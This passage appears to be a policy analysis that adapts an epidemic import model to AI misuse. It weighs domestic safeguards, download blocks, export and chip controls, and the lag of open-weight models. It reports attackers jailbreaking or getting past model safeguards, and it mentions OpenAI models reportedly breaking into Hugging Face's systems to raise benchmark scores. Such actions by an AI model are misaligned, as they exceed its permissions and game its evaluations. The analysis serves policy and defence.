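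Karatayev, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown*, simulated COVID-19 in Ontario, Canada, to see what happens when counties set their own rules. Each county closed its schools and workplaces when confirmed cases passed a trigger level, and reopened them when cases fell. When the trigger level differed between counties, both infections and days of closure increased. Counties that reopened too soon sent infections to their neighbours, which then had to close again.

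Counties could coordinate by sharing a trigger for closure without all closing at the same time. In a simulation by Karatayev and colleagues, closing county by county with a shared trigger took 22% fewer person-days of closure than closing the whole province together, for about the same number of infections. However, they varied the triggers at random, so the simulation doesn't show which triggers counties would choose in their own interest.

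Small counties in the simulation often had no cases for a while, until travellers brought the virus back from large cities where it never disappeared. A county can have no cases while its province still does, so whether a disease counts as eliminated can depend on the size of the area, as Metcalf, Andriamandimby and colleagues note in *Challenges in predicting endemic establishment or elimination of novel pathogens*.

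### Places that reached zero on their own

Several places kept COVID-19 at or near zero for long periods while it spread elsewhere. New Zealand did so with its 14-day border quarantine. In Atlantic Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador made non-residents declare their travel and isolate for 14 days, and it went about ten months between its first and second outbreaks. Prince Edward Island, which has only one bridge for road access, had no substantial outbreak before June 2021. According to Arino and colleagues, 11 of 25 Pacific island countries and territories had reported no cases by February 2021.

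These places are consistent with the formula, because very few infected people got past their borders. The level of infection that imports sustain depends on both R and the border, and a strict enough border can keep it below one case at a time. Once cases reached zero, a government could also relax many restrictions at home, since a high R does no harm until an infected traveller gets through.

Geography made this easier. Arino and colleagues attribute the successes to isolation, few points of entry, early action, strict quarantine and local measures that kept R near or below 1. Most of their examples are islands or remote territories, but they also list China and Vietnam, which have long land borders. The pattern is similar for malaria. Cohen and colleagues report that 24 countries that eliminated it during the global campaign of the 1950s and 1960s were still free of it in 2010. Most were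 islands or bordered another country that had succeeded.

Even those countries have occasional outbreaks. The United States has about 1,200 imported malaria cases a year, and 156 people caught the disease locally between 1957 and 2003. Cohen and colleagues calculate that R would have to be about 0.04 for the country to have less than a 25% chance of three or more local cases in a year. They consider it practically impossible for any country to prevent all local transmission while imports continue. The World Health Organization's rules allowed a country with isolated local cases to qualify as malaria-free if it had gone three years without a cluster of three or more linked cases.

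More transmissible variants of COVID-19 got past borders more often and spread faster once inside. Suppose a new variant spreads 50% more easily, and a region with two imported cases per generation keeps its controls the same. If R was 0.5, it rises to 0.75, and the steady level of infection doubles from 4 cases per generation to 8. If R was 0.8, it rises to 1.2, and cases keep growing instead of levelling off.

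Newfoundland and Labrador had several outbreaks within eight months of Delta's arrival, and later failed to eliminate Omicron. New Zealand's government announced in October 2021 that it was moving away from elimination. An 11-week lockdown in Melbourne did not eliminate Delta. The lockdown ended that October because the state of Victoria had met its vaccination targets, while it was reporting 2,232 new cases a day.

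## What counts as a case, an import and zero when the hazard is an AI capability

Before anyone can use the formula C = m / (1 − R) for AI misuse, they have to decide what counts as a case (C) and what counts as an imported case (m).

### Incidents, people or models

A "case" of AI misuse could be a harmful incident, a malicious person or group that has the capability, or a capable model in public circulation. Each choice gives "import" and "zero" a different meaning.

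| If a case is | An import is | Zero means |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful incident | An incident at home that involves a model from abroad | Nobody in the country suffers harm from AI misuse |
| A malicious person with the capability | Such a person arriving, or a resident getting hold of a foreign model | Nobody in the country who wants to do harm has the means |
| A capable model in circulation | A copy entering the country | The country contains no copies |

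Models are the easiest to count. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number of models on Hugging Face that people had retrained to remove their safeguards at about 7,000. According to Alger (2026), the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026, and more than 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. The two searches used different labels, so they don't show that the number fell. Downloads are also a poor measure of danger, because one person may download a model many times, some people want an unrestricted model for fiction or security research, and the labels don't indicate how capable a model is. Reaching zero on this measure would mean removing every copy in the country, including copies that nobody would ever misuse.

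A malicious person with the capability is more like an infected person, since both can go on to cause harm. But a government can't test people for bad intentions, and how much a model helps depends on the skills and resources its user already has. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An amateur trying to do the same with that model might make no progress.

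Incidents are harder to count than models, because attackers hide and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. But incidents are what a government wants to prevent, and they best match the cost model, in which each case a region has to deal with adds to its costs. So it makes sense to treat incidents as the outcome and publicly available models as the stock from which incidents can arise.

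An incident is imported if it harms people in a country and involves a model from abroad, or a copy running abroad, that the country's own safeguards don't cover. If foreign hackers attack an American hospital with GLM-5.3, the United States has an imported incident. If they use a jailbroken Fable 5, the incident is not imported, because American safeguards applied to the model and failed.

For most countries, nearly every serious incident would be imported. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the top models. Even strict regulation of its own developers would therefore barely affect a third country's risk.

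The stock also behaves differently from the stock of infected people. Patients recover, so their number falls soon after new infections do. A published model stays available because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers can't undo a release. One copy can contribute to any number of incidents.

### How a capability crosses a border

Infected travellers have to enter a region to start an outbreak there, but an AI capability can reach or harm a country's residents in several ways.

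- **Downloaded weights.** Someone in the country downloads a foreign open-weight model and runs it privately.
- **Hosted access from abroad.** The model stays on a foreign developer's machines, and only requests and answers cross the border. The user's own government doesn't control the developer's safeguards. A reseller between the two can make it harder to know who the user is.
- **Copying.** In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Thieves may also take the weights themselves. Experts at meetings described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) treated such theft as a geopolitical risk, partly because many kinds of actors could adapt a stolen model.
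- **Independent development.** A foreign developer reaches the same ability through its own research. Controls on the first country's models have no effect on this.
- **Attacks launched from abroad.** The attacker and the model both stay outside the victim's country.

Attacks from abroad are the hardest to fit into the epidemic model, because the AI capability doesn't have to enter the victim's country. According to VentureBeat, a small group of Russian-speaking hackers used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries within five weeks. In most of those countries, a domestic ban on the tools would not have prevented the attacks.

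*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups take to obtain an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Each route would provide a substitute at some rate per year. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait is 1 divided by the sum. In Commey's baseline, the total rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, so their average wait is about 1.05 years.

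Suppose that foreign releases account for 0.5 of that rate, resellers for 0.3, and theft and distillation together for 0.15. (Commey doesn't divide the rate, so this split is invented.) Blocking every foreign release would reduce the total to 0.45 and lengthen the average wait by about 14 months, to 2.2 years, but the adversaries would still eventually get a substitute. The total of 0.95 is also an assumption, and the rates would not simply add up if one event, such as a police operation, closed several routes at once.

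Some kinds of misuse also need things other than AI. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a chain in which an actor combines AI with other capabilities, carries out the misuse and causes harm. Someone who uses AI to design a toxin still needs the ingredients to make it. Customs officers can look for chemicals even when they can't look for model files, so the border premise may hold better for chemical and biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

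### Why there is no clear counterpart of R

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Each incident therefore begins with a person who decides to do harm. An infected person can infect others, but a copy of GLM-5.3 doesn't make other models dangerous, and being the victim of an AI-assisted theft doesn't cause someone to commit one.

If R is 0, the formula reduces to C = m, so each import counts once and causes no further cases. This helps governments, because incidents don't multiply as infections do when R is above 1. But zero is less stable for AI misuse than for a disease. A region that has eliminated a disease and closed its border will stay at zero without further measures at home, whereas a country with no AI misuse this year can have an incident next year because one resident changes his mind. The monkeypox cases that people in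 the Congo caught from animals are a better comparison than a self-sustaining epidemic, because new cases kept arising from a source that remained in place.

Sharing tools is closer to contagion. Someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the modified model, and others can pass it on. But the number of new users doesn't depend on the number of existing ones, because ten people or ten million can use the same upload. Similarly, many people can fall ill from one contaminated well without infecting each other.

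Imitation among criminals is a better candidate. If each successful attack inspired a certain number of others, that number would work much like R. Criminals are interested in AI. According to Tech Brew (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than other models. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% compared with 2024.

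That rise could come from imitation, from better and cheaper models, or from the same groups attacking more often. CrowdStrike found that most groups that took up AI increased their attacks. The monkeypox researchers had a similar problem explaining a 20-fold rise in cases. Health officials can often ask patients where they caught a disease, but criminals rarely tell investigators where they got an idea. Even if someone measured an R for imitation, border controls would do little to lower it, since news of a successful attack spreads across borders anyway.

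AI systems can also cause harm without anyone misusing them. ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems were looking for information that would improve their scores on a cybersecurity benchmark. A system that copied itself from machine to machine would literally have a reproduction number. But Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse excludes events that nobody intended.

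Other ideas from public health may still be useful without an R. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian suggests early-warning systems and information sharing modelled on those for disease, though he cautions that the disease systems don't transfer directly. Such systems can be useful whether or not incidents cause one another.

### From attempts to incidents

Without an R, a simple way to estimate incidents is to multiply three quantities:

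incidents per year = actors × attempts per actor × success rate

This is true by definition, but it is useful because it separates the ways a safeguard can help. A safeguard can make people give up, try less often or fail when they try.

Suppose 50 people each make two attempts a year to cause a certain kind of harm with AI, and 2% of attempts succeed. The 100 attempts lead to an average of 2 incidents a year. The government then requires safeguards that block 95% of attempts with domestic models. If everyone whose attempt was blocked gave up, 5 attempts would go ahead, and the country could expect 0.1 incidents a year.

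But some people will look for another model. Chan calls it "safety arbitrage" when misusers choose systems from whichever country has the fewest restrictions on them. Suppose that 80% of the blocked attempts go ahead with a foreign open-weight model that is 70% as effective, so that 1.4% of them succeed.

| What happens to the attempt | Attempts per year | Success rate | Expected incidents per year |
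|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past the domestic safeguards | 5 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Moves to the foreign model | 76 | 1.4% | 1.06 |
| Ends when the safeguards block it | 19 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 1.16 |

Safeguards that block 95% of attempts reduce expected incidents by 42%, from 2 a year to 1.16. About nine in ten of the remaining incidents are imported, whereas all incidents were domestic before.

In general, if safeguards block a share b of attempts, a share s of those switch, and the foreign model is e times as effective, then incidents fall to this fraction of their original number:

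1 − b(1 − se)

Perfect domestic safeguards (b = 1) would still leave 1.12 incidents a year, so blocking the last 5% of attempts would prevent only 0.04 incidents a year. Halving the share who switch, to 40%, would cut the total to 0.63. If the foreign model fully matched the domestic one, the total would rise to 1.62.

Attempts may also increase. If AI agents let each person try four times a year instead of twice, the country would expect 2.33 incidents with the safeguards in place, more than it had at the start without them. The 89% rise that CrowdStrike observed is close to such a doubling.

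The remaining risk also depends on who switches. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who can pursue substitutes, from opportunists, whom even removable safeguards may deter. Suppose skilled groups make 10 of the 100 attempts and succeed 11% of the time, while opportunists make the other 90 and succeed 1% of the time. This again gives 2 incidents a year. The safeguards block 95% of attempts by both groups. All the blocked skilled attempts move to the foreign model, but only 30% of the blocked opportunistic ones do. Overall, 37% of blocked attempts move, and the expected number of incidents is about 1.01 a year. If both groups' blocked attempts moved at the same 37% rate, it would be 0.59.

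The relative effectiveness of the foreign model depends on the task. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed 3 of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was behind those of the leading models. An attacker whose plan resembles one of those three scenarios might lose little by switching to GLM-5.3, while the model might be no help to one who needs a stronger model. An average relative effectiveness, such as 70%, can hide this difference between attackers.

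In the epidemic model, the level of infection that a lone region accepts is low by construction, because the region chooses how many cases to let in. A country that sets AI safeguards alone doesn't choose its level of misuse this way. It has to show that the level is low, and the strength of its own safeguards is not enough evidence.

### What is known about recent misuse

In several of the best-known publicly reported cases of AI misuse, attackers used closed American models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 targets around the world. The agent carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A few months later, reports emerged that attackers had also used Claude in a breach in Mexico that exposed taxpayers' records. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, according to VentureBeat,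 but the attackers already had the data. For Mexico this was an imported incident, because the safeguards that failed belonged to a foreign company.

Other attackers have used Chinese open-weight models, sometimes alongside American ones. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong that Chinese attackers were using. The attackers used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Their targets included government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations. The two accounts could overlap, so counting them as separate campaigns would be risky.

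The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software. DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China, but TeamT5 could not always identify the model used, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). Even when investigators can identify a DeepSeek model, they may not know whether the attacker used the company's hosted service or downloaded the model and ran a private copy, which could be anywhere in the world.

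CrowdStrike studied four groups active between May and August 2026. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the groups used mostly versions of Claude and sometimes DeepSeek, and that all four got past the models' safeguards. The victims included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the groups broke into many organisations with only simple software for running AI agents.

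A group called CyberCartel combined models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It went after more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. If a group like this loses access to one model, it may just rely more on the others.

These cases suggest that most attackers don't yet need to switch to open-weight models, though they may undercount attackers who already have. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's security research group, also found hackers of all skill levels using mostly closed models. But Talos and CrowdStrike both learned about these hackers from material the hackers had left exposed online. Some of the Talos material came from machines running Claude Code and other coding tools built around closed models,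 which makes closed models more likely to turn up. A careful attacker with a private copy of an open-weight model leaves much less for investigators to find.

The cases also suggest that the share of attackers who switch models will rise as safeguards improve. Attackers who can get past Claude's safeguards have little reason to use a weaker model, but more will switch as those safeguards get better, and the resulting imported incidents will offset part of the improvement. The example above assumed safeguards that block 95% of attempts, so today's low use of open-weight models is a poor guide to how many attackers would switch in that case.

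Casper says that people who generate sexual images of children already prefer open models because these run offline on the offender's own device, where others have little chance to moderate the content.

### The prospect of a major terrorist attack

The number of incidents depends on how serious an event has to be to count. In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and colleagues. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It considers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, describes two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

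In an interview in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on advanced AI. No event had met this definition when the study came out, although AI-assisted break-ins were already common. A government could therefore truthfully report zero major events while the number of smaller ones grew.

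Casper expects the first major event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Only a well-safeguarded closed model would prove him wrong, so the prediction is cautious. It also does not settle how much a single government could do. The government with authority over a closed model's developer could have required better safeguards, but an open-weight model may have come from a country where the victims' government has no authority.

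Some terrorism researchers are more sceptical. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. However, AI chatbots are now cheap and easy to use, so a preference for simple tools is no longer much reason to expect terrorists to avoid them.

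There is some direct evidence that they don't. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. It also reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Juelich co-wrote the Belfer study, so her article is not independent support for it. Getting a plan is also much easier than carrying out an attack. But all four chatbots are closed American products, so American rules could still reduce that kind of help, even though some of the people they stopped would turn to models from elsewhere.

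## Whether a country can keep a capability out at its border

A country can reduce imported incidents only by making foreign models harder to get or slower to appear. The epidemic model assumes that a region can always cut its imports further, down to zero, by spending more. For AI, measures include blocking downloads, restricting the sites and companies that host models, requiring export licences for hosted models, and limiting the supply of chips.

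A block on downloads controls what enters a country, as quarantine does. Export licences and chip controls apply to what leaves, so they mainly affect what people abroad can do. If the United States stops foreigners from using Fable 5, they can't attack an American hospital with that model, but people in the United States can still download GLM-5.3. Chip controls can later reduce the number of models that come in, because foreign developers need chips to train the models they publish.

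The main American measures of 2026 were export controls, but the government also has a legal basis for restricting imports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mentions an executive order on threats from foreign adversaries to American communications technology, and describes it as designed for imports.

### Blocking downloads and hosting sites

A government could order internet providers to block the pages that offer GLM-5.3, or order platforms such as Hugging Face to remove it. Either measure would stop people who download models out of curiosity, but a determined person would soon get around it. GLM-5.3 takes up 320 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so someone could carry it into the country on a portable drive. A resident could also reach a foreign site through a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. Once one copy is in the country, its owner can easily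 duplicate it.

Altered copies of a banned model are harder for platforms to detect. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and users were increasingly making modified versions of existing ones. A platform can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but a retrained or compressed version is a different file.

Most of the burden of a block would fall on people who mean no harm. The testers for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. Countries with little computing power would lose more. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of them offer the chips that advanced AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can download a small model and run it on an ordinary server, so a block would make them more dependent on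 foreign services.

In the epidemic model, stopping nine in ten infected travellers prevents nine tenths of the cases that all infected travellers would have caused. Stopping nine in ten downloads would prevent a much smaller share of misuse, because the people who still got the file would be those who wanted it most. Attackers abroad don't need to bring the file into the country.

The example in the previous section had 1.06 incidents a year involving a foreign model. Suppose half of them come from attackers abroad, and a block makes 20% of the attackers at home give up. The block then prevents about 0.11 incidents a year. If it costs 200,000 legitimate users $100 a year each, or $20 million in total, it is worthwhile only if the average incident does at least $190 million of damage. These numbers are also invented. Even a perfect block would leave 0.53 incidents a year, because it would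 not stop attackers abroad.

For published weights, the best policy is therefore probably to leave the border open. This is the epidemic model's open-border corner, where stopping even the easiest import to block would cost more than the damage from letting it in. A government that fears extremely damaging incidents might still want a block, but it would have to believe that the block would stop the people able to cause them, who are also the best able to get around it.

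### Scarce hardware and large hosts

The best argument against leaving the border open is that a model file is useless without a machine to run it. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding GLM-5.3 at one byte per weight takes at least three of them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed, and would take at least 20.

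Few people own such machines, so most users of the largest models rely on companies that host them. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write). That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. A government could require large hosts to screen requests, identify their customers and ban those who misuse a model. These rules would restore several safeguards that a developer gives up when it publishes weights. Kimi K3's licence already requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so conditions on hosts are at least workable.

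These rules would deter opportunists, but a skilled attacker can rent machines and load the model privately. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 this way, on cloud servers with H200s and newer chips. A company that only rents out machines doesn't receive the prompts, and the attacker can rent from one in another country.

Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Gomes cites an estimate that its cost falls by about 30% a year, or roughly half every two years. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on consumer machines. Rules for hosts could therefore partly keep out the largest models for a few years, mostly by stopping people who aren't very determined.

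### The export order of June 2026

A developer can switch off a hosted model far more easily than anyone can recall a file. The American order of 12 June 2026 showed how quickly this works and how much can be lost. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

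That Friday evening, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide, including for Americans.

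The two sides resolved the dispute in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exports of the models no longer required a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

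Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised government testers computing power and early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. The government thus gave up a border control in return for stronger domestic safeguards.

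There is little evidence that the shutdown itself prevented misuse. Amazon researchers had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could match Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to a Chinese model and kept this ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the finding covers only one jailbreak, not everything an attacker might have got from Fable 5.

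Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to what the user could already do with existing tools, including weaker AI models. A government that used such a scale would have to consider substitutes before it restricted a model.

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review points out that users receive answers to their prompts, but never the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can use many such answers to copy a model through distillation. But under Commerce's earlier rules, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also disputed that access is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

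The government also made a less formal request, asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. A vetted list avoids the need to check the nationality of millions of users, but it denies the model to everyone who isn't on it.

### Chips and remote access

The United States has also tried to control model weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The requirement did not cover open-weight models. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

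On 19 November 2026 BIS formally removed the export category for model weights and, in the same rule, tightened the controls on chips. Until then, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not import, because BIS had said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power remotely was not subject to export controls (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). BIS (2026) says the new rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

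An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

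A threshold of 760 H200s affects companies that train large models or serve many customers. It hardly affects someone who wants to misuse a published model, since GLM-5.3 fits on three H200s. The rule can slow the arrival of new foreign models but does nothing about those already in circulation. It also burdens chipmakers, data-centre operators and their customers, including many with no connection to misuse.

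Chips have also got past export controls. Gomes cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese companies had obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded in May 2026 with guidance that such purchases had needed licences since 2023. The new rule may also have a gap. It adds up the computing power of linked data centres but not of unlinked ones, so a Chinese developer might rent from several unlinked centres that each stay below the threshold.

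American policy has not moved steadily towards stricter control either. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get licences to send some advanced chips to China. It is too early to judge the November rule, because data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

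Even if border controls can't keep a capability out, they may still affect when it arrives. Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by comparing its release date with those of closed models that perform about as well. In July 2026, AISI published a detailed measurement of this lag for cyber abilities. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 needed the skills of an apprentice, 19 those of a practitioner and 8 those of an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

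GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even at release. AISI's overall estimate of a four to seven month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

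The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2. These are estimates based on the developers' list prices.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder. But AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the results from the 70 tasks because it used only a few networks. It also warns that the results don't measure other abilities or predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5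 made in April 2026.

On 23 July, a joint British and American evaluation measured those jumps. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. On ExploitBench it scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

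This wide gap is compatible with a lag of several months. A sudden improvement in closed models widens the gap in scores at once, whereas the lag depends on how long open-weight models take to reach the new level. The evaluation was also preliminary. The testers estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and compared it with American models whose outer safeguards they had switched off. Those safeguards would stop many real attackers, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3's disadvantage would therefore be smaller than the gap in scores for someone choosing between the publicly available versions. Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

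The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain part of the gap. A White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would learn little about hacking. If this is right, safeguards on American models can also slow the development of hacking skills in foreign models that copy them. But the accusation is unproven, and a developer can train for hacking directly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

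Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is less reassuring. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. Irregular concludes that the gap with closed models may be shrinking on some long tasks.

More recently, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general abilities on 3 December 2026.

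| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Cyber, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | AISI |
| Cyber, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Cyber, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
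| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

The estimates range from about three to seven months. They don't show a clear trend since mid-2026, because they use different tests and models. Some abilities can also spread faster than the average. GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about five months after Mythos Preview, although Epoch AI puts it slightly further behind overall.

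### What a delay is worth

The lag protects a country only if the closed models that already have an ability are well safeguarded. If Mythos Preview had been open to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers would not have had to wait for GLM-5.3. A country that safeguards its own developers' models therefore delays attackers' access to each new ability by roughly three to seven months at current rates. Chip controls may lengthen this delay, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

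A delay prevents less harm than a lasting reduction in imports. Suppose a new ability leads to two incidents a year once anyone can download it. A six-month delay prevents one incident. After that, there are two a year, just as there would be without the delay. In the epidemic model, by contrast, halving imports halves cases for as long as the border measures last.

Now suppose that a new ability of this kind appears at the start of every year and the old ones remain just as dangerous. In the first year, a six-month delay cuts incidents from two to one. In the fifth year, it cuts them only from ten to nine, because four older abilities are already available all year. The delay still prevents one incident a year, but only defences that make the older abilities less dangerous can stop the yearly total from rising.

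### Whether restrictions push people towards less governed models

Gomes argues that restrictions can make matters worse, because people who lose access to a monitored model still want to use AI. Some will use tools that their employer or government can't see, some will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others will turn to developers outside Western regulation. The authorities would then know less about how people use AI, and the risk might barely fall.

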